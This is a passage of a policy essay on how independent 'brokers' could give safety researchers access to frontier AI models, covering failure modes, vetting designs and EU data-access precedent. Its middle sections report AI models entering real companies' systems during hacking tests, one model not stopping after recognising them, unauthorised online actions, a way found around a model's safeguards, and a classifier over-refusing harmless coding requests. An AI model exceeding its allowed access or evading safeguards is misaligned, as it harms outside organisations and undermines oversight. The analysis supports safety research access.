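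Brokers might also disagree about what counts as success. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of this kind treat science as collective problem-solving. That description fits the search for a molecule's structure, where everyone can recognise the answer. But in alignment, one broker might accept a reliable way to contain an untrustworthy AI model, while another might insist on a model that people can trust without containment. A single broker would have to choose one standard or knowingly support both.

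A planned portfolio also has to last, and a single broker might begin with 43 places for B but move them to A after two disappointing years. Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants for groups that pursue unpopular theories, partly because a laboratory cannot easily change its equipment and expertise. They also suggest extra compensation for researchers whose projects are less likely to bring them credit. A broker could promise such groups several years of access, or use the lotteries and reserved places that some funders have tried. Having several brokers would also give B some protection if one of them stopped supporting it.

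### When spreading the work goes wrong

Several brokers may unknowingly pay for the same study. If a tenth of the 100 teams only repeated other teams' work, the best split of the remaining 90 would succeed about 75% of the time instead of 78%. Such a small loss would hardly justify a single broker, and some repeated studies would be valuable checks. The shared register suggested earlier for tracking refusals would also help brokers avoid accidental repetition.

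The earlier formula assumes that the first team contributes most, which is a more serious problem if an approach needs many teams before it produces anything. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly at first, speed up once enough people have joined, and then slow down again. If each method can reach its full potential with fewer than half of the available researchers, the community should divide them between the methods. If either method would need everyone, they should all work on the more promising one.

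Under this second formula, if either approach needs 100 teams to reach its full potential, putting every team on A would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a 57–43 split. Alignment approaches that need large shared tools or datasets might behave like this, while a clever theoretical idea might need only a few people.

In such cases, researchers may also all stay on A, even when dividing them between A and B would be better, because a single team that moves to B achieves almost nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move a whole group at once. A large broker could do the same by admitting 20 teams to work on B together. If four small brokers each admitted two or three teams, the group might be too small to succeed, unless the brokers agreed to specialise or combine their places.

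A variety of research approaches can also help people who want to delay a conclusion. Wu and O'Connor cite the tobacco industry, which funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could similarly give its best access to whichever broker favoured the most reassuring approach, then use that broker's results to cast doubt on the other brokers' findings. Several brokers would make this easier, unless developers had to offer all of them the same access.

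Some approaches are dangerous to study. Wu and O'Connor give the example of nuclear tests, which contaminate land even if scientists learn something from them. In AI, researchers might want to train a powerful model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception. Such a model could do real harm if it escaped their control.

In the 100-team example, moving 43 teams to B raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points. Suppose work on B could cause an accident as harmful as success would be beneficial, while work on A could not. Moving 43 teams would then be worthwhile only if each team's risk of causing an accident were below about 0.5%. Moving only ten would be worthwhile up to a risk of about 0.9% each, because the first few teams add the most to the chance of success. It may therefore be worth assigning a few carefully supervised teams to a hazardous approach, but not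 an equal share. With several brokers, each might admit a few such teams without knowing how many the others had admitted, so the shared hazard check would need to limit the total.

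## What fails when a broker fails

A team that a broker has admitted still depends on it for accounts, a place in the secure facility and the agreement with the developer. A sole broker is therefore a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops the whole system. Whether a second broker would help depends on what has gone wrong:

- Somebody steals or misuses what the broker protects (a breach).
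- The broker shuts down (a closure).
- Applications arrive faster than the broker can review them (a backlog).
- The broker adopts a bad rule and applies it to everyone (a wrong policy).

### Breaches

A breach could expose model weights, researchers' login details or unpublished findings about a model's weaknesses. Every extra organisation with access is another place where a breach can happen. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached a restricted model through a vendor's systems, days after its limited release.

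In an invented example, each broker has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. With four brokers, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Over ten years, the chance is 18% with one broker and 55% with four.

If four brokers all hold the same model weights, a thief only has to break into one of them, so theft is almost four times as likely as with a single broker. To bring the combined risk back down to 2%, each broker would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5%, probably with a smaller security budget than a single broker would have.

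Now suppose the brokers hold no weights, and each keeps the confidential files of a quarter of the projects. The expected share of projects exposed each year is 4 × 2% × ¼ = 2%, the same as with one broker. With four brokers, breaches are more frequent, about once in 13 years rather than once in 50, but each usually exposes only a quarter of the projects instead of all of them.

Four brokers are better than one if large breaches do disproportionate harm. If harm rises with the square of the share exposed, exposing everything is 16 times as bad as exposing a quarter, and having four brokers reduces the expected harm by nearly three-quarters. Four brokers are worse than one if even a small breach would lead developers to shut out all outside researchers.

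### Closures and backlogs

A second broker is most useful when the first one closes. If four brokers share 200 projects equally, a closure strands 50 projects instead of all 200. But the remaining three can take on those 50 only if each has room for about 67 projects. Any of the four could close, so together they need about 267 places for 200 projects. Brokers that compete on cost will be tempted to cut the spare places, because they go unused unless another broker closes.

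Another broker also helps with a backlog when the cause is one broker's own troubles, such as the resignation of two senior reviewers, but not when the whole field is short of reviewers.

Several brokers could make a general backlog worse. Teams worried about delay might apply to two brokers at once, which would double the number of applications to review. The brokers would also tend to be busy at the same time, because a powerful new model would attract applications to all of them.

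### Wrong policies

Suppose a broker decides that no university team may use a helpful-only model. If it is the only broker, university research that needs such a model stops until someone persuades the broker to reverse its decision. If there are several brokers, teams can apply to another one.

A second broker doesn't help if the first one's policy is too lax, which is one reason for a shared hazard check. But if that check were too strict, no other broker could correct it, so it would need its own appeals process.

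### Causes that stop every broker at once

Backup brokers help much less when one event can close all of them. Suppose each broker has a 5% chance of closing in any year. In the last column of this table, one percentage point of that risk comes from an event that closes every broker, such as the collapse of a shared funder.

| Number of brokers | Chance that all close, with independent causes | Chance that all close, with a 1% common cause |
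| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

If brokers share a common cause of failure, a second broker provides nearly all the protection that extra brokers can offer. With two brokers in place, halving the common risk would help more than adding a third and fourth, because it would cut the chance of losing both to about 0.7%.

Common causes also change the chance of a breach. If half of each broker's 2% annual risk came from a supplier they all used, the chance of at least one breach in a year would fall from 7.8% to 4.9%, but the chance of all four being breached in the same year would rise from about one in six million to 1%.

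### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order led to all users losing access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

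On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

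The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that several weaker models could produce the same results, and that such a narrow finding did not justify withdrawing a product. The company was defending its own model, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging the dispute.

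Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let a limited group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It did not say how many there were or how it had chosen them, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the status of Mythos 5's international users, including the European Commission, was still undefined, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*.

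The suspension hurt even organisations that the US government presumably wanted to protect. GovCon Wire cites a report that parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5. The Canadian government's cybersecurity centre had gained access to Mythos just over a week before the ban, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*.

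It is unclear how many safety studies the suspension interrupted. A team that had just begun 20 business days of work on Fable 5 would have lost more than half of them. It would also have returned to a slightly different system, because Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. A study of how often the model refused such requests might have had to start again.

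A single point of control can cause this kind of loss, but having several brokers would not have prevented it, because access was stopped before it reached them. If the government and the developer allow access 95% of the time, adding brokers cannot raise availability above 95%. A broker in another country would not have helped either, since the order covered foreign nationals everywhere.

If a broker had already verified researchers' nationalities, Anthropic could perhaps have restored access for the Americans before the order ended. Foreign researchers would still have had to wait. A single broker could have kept those records as well as several could.

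Switching to another developer would also have protected researchers only partly. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). American developers are therefore not fully independent backups for one another. Researchers could still have used older models and models with published weights, if those suited their question.

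The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now controls the release of frontier models in practice, without authority from Congress. The think tank strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the outcome came from working closely with Anthropic. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

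Such a process could reduce the risk of sudden stops, which extra brokers cannot do. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees might protect foreign researchers better than a contract with a broker, but a government that overrides a contract on national security grounds might also break its guarantee.

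A developer can also stop access on its own. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic refused the UK's AI Security Institute access to its newer model. If a well-connected government institute can lose access, a broker for university teams probably could too.

### One contractor, four developers

Organisations that look independent may rely on the same supplier. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, for example, tests frontier models' hacking abilities for several developers. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations.

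Irregular had built the tests around a fictional company. By mistake, the company's name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments were connected to the internet, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The models could therefore take real systems to be part of the exercise.

The public learned about this in stages. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents the following week. OpenAI's incident was separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

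Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue, and said it had told the developers in late July. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one problem at one supplier largely accounted for what looked like four companies losing control of their models.

The companies have an interest in blaming their contractor, Irregular, which in turn has an interest in calling the problem a simple error. The Record quotes a critic who complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's account. Still, the main facts seem fairly secure. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic and OpenAI also described a misconfigured test environment, and Google said it had worked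 with its testing partner to change the procedures.

The shared environment does not explain everything the models did. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Gemini stopped after it recognised that the systems belonged to real companies, whereas Claude did not. Google says the incidents caused no damage and were not a sign of misalignment.

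Four brokers could be just as exposed as one if they hired the same security contractor or bought identity checks from the same company. They might also learn of a problem late. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, which notified the developers about two months after Google's tests.

A shared supplier does have an advantage, because one repair can protect every client. Using a different tester doesn't guarantee safety either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

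### What makes a backup real

Brokers need separate funding if one is to survive when another runs out of money, but they can still share funders. Suppose three funders support three brokers of equal size. If each funder pays for one broker and one funder leaves, a broker closes. If each funder instead pays a third of every broker's budget and one leaves, all three brokers lose a third of their income, but they may all survive. Sharing funders is safer as long as the brokers can survive a cut of that size and the funders are unlikely to leave together.

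A reserve would also give a closing broker time to hand over its work. If choosing projects costs $1 million a year, as assumed earlier, a six-month reserve would be $500,000. A facility that costs $20 million a year to keep open would need $10 million, so arranging emergency places at another site might be cheaper.

Separate suppliers matter most for services where one fault could expose or stop everything, such as secure computing, login systems and identity checks. Brokers would also have to check who supplies their suppliers, because two security contractors may rent space from the same cloud provider. Duplicating a whole facility is expensive, so brokers that share one could at least keep copies of their records and login systems with different suppliers.

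If vetting records were portable, a team could move to another broker without repeating every check. If vetting takes eight weeks and an unreleased model is available for four, a team that has to start again will miss the model. The record could list which checks the first broker made, when it made them, what evidence it used and which access it approved. The new broker would then check only what had changed.

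Portable vetting can also spread mistakes. After a closure or during a backlog, there may be no reason to doubt the old checks. After a breach, the new broker should issue fresh login details and examine the records for tampering. If the first broker's vetting policy was too lax, the new broker should repeat the relevant checks.

The team also needs an agreement that remains in force after the move. A developer could otherwise use a broker's closure to end an embarrassing study or demand a veto over publication. The original contract could name a successor and require the developer to continue on the same terms, including the deadline for redactions and the right to publish. It could also settle who receives the confidential files and who is liable for mistakes made before the transfer. Coast IRB, the ethics board that approved GAO's fake device, planned to close only after other boards had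 taken over its studies, but a bankrupt broker might not last that long.

Brokers could test these arrangements by moving two or three low-risk projects between them each year. They would record how long each team went without access and whether the developer honoured the old terms. If a trial move took six weeks, the brokers would learn of a serious problem while the first broker was still open to help fix it.

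## Designs that share some functions and divide others

Brokers could share the functions that work best in one place and keep the rest separate. For researchers, the designs below differ mainly in what they can do after a refusal. Suppose the three university researchers propose their sandbagging study, which needs eight weeks of access to an unreleased model's activations, and the first person to judge its merit rejects it because she thinks an open-weights model would be enough.

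### One hazard office, several merit reviewers

The team applies first to a hazard office that also runs the secure facility. The office checks the researchers' identities and security and clears them to read activations through a restricted interface. After one merit reviewer rejects the study, the team takes it to another, who approves it. The office doesn't repeat its check unless the team asks for more access, such as permission to fine-tune the model.

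Only the hazard office can stop the project on its own. The developer has to accept the office's clearance and host any cleared project that a reviewer approves, up to an agreed number. A funder or the developers would pay the facility's fixed costs, and each merit reviewer would need money for its own staff.

If four reviewers approve 300 projects for 200 places, somebody has to choose which projects go ahead. If the hazard office chooses, it becomes the final merit reviewer. Giving each reviewer 50 places to fill would avoid this. Sharing one hazard office also means that no new project can start if it closes.

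### Full brokers, assigned by lot

In another design, several brokers each do the whole job, but all must meet the same minimum standard, which might require identity checks and accounts that expire automatically. A central office assigns each team a broker at random, as in the system adapted earlier from the Gujarat experiment. When the first broker refuses the sandbagging study, the office randomly picks another, which runs its own hazard check and merit review and admits the team.

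A refusal becomes final only when a second broker agrees. A central pool pays each broker the same fee whatever it decides. The developer must accept whichever broker is chosen by lot. Five developers and four brokers would therefore need 20 agreements, unless they all signed one standard contract.

The minimum standard is the weak point. It can require a broker to collect two references, but a careless broker may never phone the referees. A broker who is paid a flat fee and assigned work gains nothing by being careful, so the undercover checks suggested earlier would still be necessary.

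### One broker and an appeal panel

The third design has a single broker, but a team can appeal to a panel appointed by a different body. The panel reads the sandbagging proposal before it sees the broker's reasons, decides that the study is worthwhile, and orders the broker to arrange access. It can overrule the broker on merit but not on hazards.

An appeals panel would be cheap. If it heard 60 appeals a year at $5,000 each, it would add $1,500 to the cost of each of 200 projects. A funder should pay the panel directly, because a broker that controlled the panel's budget could underfund it. The developer would deal with only one broker, but would have to treat the panel's decisions as the broker's own.

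Delay could make the appeal useless. If the model is available for 12 weeks before release, and the broker and the panel each take four weeks to decide, the team has four weeks left for an eight-week study. Researchers who will need the broker again may also be reluctant to appeal.

The next table applies these designs to the earlier example of 980 sound applications and 20 hazardous ones. It assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another and that refused teams use every further chance the design allows.

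| Design | Sound projects admitted | Hazardous projects admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared hazard check, three merit reviewers | 914 | 1.0 |
| Full brokers by lot, one reassignment | 892 | 1.95 |
| One broker, appeal on merit only | 866 | 1.0 |

If only half the sound teams that failed the merit review appealed, the single broker and its panel would admit about 776 sound projects. If every eligible team appealed, letting the panel also order a second hazard check would add about 43 sound projects and nearly one hazardous one.

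### How Europe vets researchers who want platform data

The European Union already has a mixed system for access to large online platforms' data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers can get some of these companies' private data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a public regulator that vets the researchers.

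Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. In either case, the coordinator in the platform's country decides, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. The home coordinator only makes an initial assessment and forwards it with the application.

For most of the big platforms, that gate is in Ireland. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services the EU had designated by September 2025. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that 103 researchers in the regulator's survey planned to make a total of 602 applications within a year. If three-fifths of those went to Ireland, in line with its share of the platforms, and each took 80 working days, about 110 would be open at any time.

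Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply in their home country first because the Irish regulator expects many applications. This may improve the paperwork, but the regulator still has to make the full assessment itself.

Early applications were far fewer than the survey suggested. The detailed rules took effect in late October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission did not say how many of these involved platforms based in Ireland.

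Coordinators had still approved no access requests by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. This account is second-hand, from a report of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) seems to contradict it, saying that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, which it sent to the German coordinator in the first week.

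There were only 49 applications after nearly seven months, so volume alone is a poor explanation for the delay. Bruns reports that coordinators examine applications closely and go back and forth with researchers several times before considering approval. Researchers studying several platforms must also apply separately for each one.

### A refusal from Dublin

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first refusals in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data to study how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

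The team failed five of the seven criteria. They worked full time at universities, but had not shown that they qualified as vetted researchers because some of their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their data security and independence from commercial interests, a better justification for the data and time periods they requested, and a clearer account of what they would publish.

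Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared their application as they would a grant proposal, but the procedure turned out to be a legal one, and they had applied before much of the official guidance came out. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so less experienced applicants would probably struggle too. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A small university may not have such staff to spare, but a broker could provide them.

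Irish law gives refused researchers 14 days to request a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The review resembles the appeal design if the reviewers are independent of those who made the first decision.

### What a legal duty changes

Once a coordinator approves a project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, but the coordinator decides whether to grant them. An AI broker without legal powers could only try to persuade the developer. Ireland's coordinator had not yet sent such a request when the law firm Matheson described the process in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, so this part of the system had little or no track record.

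When the company vets researchers itself, as it does for public data under Article 40(12), it may reject most requests. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of requests. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for this and other violations. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections. The organisation had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

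X seems to have rejected many researchers by asking them more and more questions. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a public tracker on which no applicant had gained direct access from X. Some received what looked like prewritten questions, and their answers led to further questions. X has since promised to avoid unnecessary exchanges, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026.

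X's conduct is a good reason not to let the company decide which researchers get access. Article 40(4) gives that decision to a public body, but experience under it has not yet shown that such a body can admit researchers promptly.

Article 40 will soon apply to OpenAI. The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Ireland's regulator will help supervise ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, so the regulator's workload may grow.

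It is unclear how much OpenAI will have to share. ChatGPT has about 159 million search users in the EU, but people also chat with it without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does, researchers would probably get records about a released product, whereas the sandbagging team needs an unreleased model's activations.

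### Protecting researchers instead of selecting them

Some proposals for AI research would centralise less than a full broker. In a 2024 post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test released models. Companies would promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. Researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities.

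The legal promise needs no gatekeeper, because a court could decide afterwards whether a researcher had followed the rules. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a company's filters may not be able to distinguish researchers from criminals. Longpre and his co-authors suggest that someone impartial review requests for research accounts in advance, or at least review suspensions that seem unfair, and they think independent third parties could help. Several brokers could do this, as long as they shared a list of authorised accounts with the developers.

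Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing protections to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, and the AI developer Cohere allowed some stress testing. At that time, Anthropic and Meta still reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still recommended safe-harbour terms for evaluators' contracts, which suggests these terms had not become standard.

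A safe harbor would do little for the sandbagging team. It protects people who can already use a model, and they can't.

### A public platform for models

*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) proposed giving academics access to large models through the US National AI Research Resource, a planned public service meant to provide computing power and data. The resource would also offer a common interface through which researchers could query, fine-tune and compare models and study their internals. Developers could either let the resource host their models or keep the models on their own servers.

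The proposal would centralise the technical platform and the monitoring for misuse. Researchers could use most models easily but would have to apply for the riskier ones, and they could spend their public computing budgets on models hosted elsewhere. Several reviewers could share the platform, because the proposal does not require one committee to judge the merit of every study.

Anderljung and colleagues also argued that studying a model costs far less than training one. They estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of computing. The government could have given $500 to each of 19,000 American AI doctoral students for about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one large model at the time. Query access can therefore be cheap, though interpretability work on today's models would cost more.

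They expected private developers to be the hardest to persuade. The resource could pay companies for access, or require anyone who trained a model on its computers to share it through the platform. It could also start with models that academics shared with one another, as a proof of concept. The National Science Foundation has since piloted the resource, but frontier developers do not seem to have adopted a common platform like this.

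### A clearing house for flaws

A flaw in one AI model often exists in others, but researchers who find one may tell only one developer, or nobody. A third proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive standardized reports and pass them to everyone affected, including developers, companies that build on their models, and government agencies.

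Suppose the sandbagging team finds a prompt that makes Claude hide its hacking ability. The team would write a report describing how to reproduce the problem and how often it occurs. The center would send the report to other developers whose models might do the same, and set a date for making it public. Developers would still be responsible for fixing their own models. If a developer wanted more time, the center would help decide how much.

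This function is fairly easy to centralize because the center doesn't decide who may do research. With several centers, each might warn only some of the affected companies. However, a single center would hold details of many unrepaired flaws, so a breach could be serious. Developers might also press it to delay publication for a long time, so it should have to publish each report by a fixed date unless it gives reasons for an extension.

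The center apparently did not exist by May 2026, when Hurel and colleagues were still recommending that the field formalise coordinated disclosure and set up a platform for sharing information about security incidents.

### How a hazard check becomes a merit review

The main objection to sharing a hazard check is that it may grow into a merit review. An officer who will take the blame for an accident has reason to ask whether a study is worth the risk. She may then ask for a better research design, and soon every project could need her scientific approval before any merit reviewer sees it.

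Article 40 already mixes the two kinds of question. Coordinators check researchers' security and judge whether a study would help people understand systemic risks. A legal note on Mondaq calls that judgement inherently complex. The Irish regulator isn't overstepping its role by making it, since the law requires it, but an AI hazard office with similar powers would be making scientific decisions from the start.

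This could cancel the benefit of having several merit reviewers. In the example of 1,000 applications, the shared check passes 95% of sound projects, and three merit reviewers between them approve nearly all of those. If the check became so strict that it passed fewer than about 71% of sound projects, the system would admit fewer of them than a single ordinary broker.

It would help to require the office to give written grounds for refusing a project. The grounds would have to name a recognised risk, the part of the access that creates it, and any change that would make the project acceptable. Expecting the findings to be uninteresting would not be a valid ground. The office could tell the sandbagging team, for example, that storing activations on their own laptops might help a thief reconstruct the model, but that a restricted interface would solve this.

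A study's benefit sometimes affects whether its risk is acceptable. The office could grade each project's hazard and let merit reviewers approve higher-risk projects only when the research is correspondingly important. The office would keep an absolute veto over the worst risks, such as letting a team take away a frontier model's weights.

Deadlines would stop the office from refusing projects by delaying them. Article 40's 80 working days would be far too long, since the recommended minimum for access to a model is 20 business days. The office should also get only one round of questions before the clock restarts. Otherwise it could keep asking questions, as X did. The American agencies' Standard Application Process also has deadlines, but they pause while applicants make changes.

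If the office misses a deadline, automatic approval might be reasonable for extra queries to a released model, but it would be reckless for access to an unreleased model's internals. Applications for that access could instead go straight to a second hazard reviewer.

Publishing refusal rates would help outsiders notice if the check was becoming stricter. In the example, the hazard check refuses 20 of 300 applications (about 7%) in a typical year. If refusals rose to 45, funders would have good reason to ask why. The office should report the figures separately for each access level and developer, because a low overall rate could hide a near-ban on one kind of research.

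Requests for the deepest access may be too few for the refusal rate to be informative. If only 20 teams a year ask for white-box access, a check that refuses 7% of them on average will turn away three or more in about 15% of years by chance. Somebody outside the office would need to read each refusal, with permission to see the confidential details.
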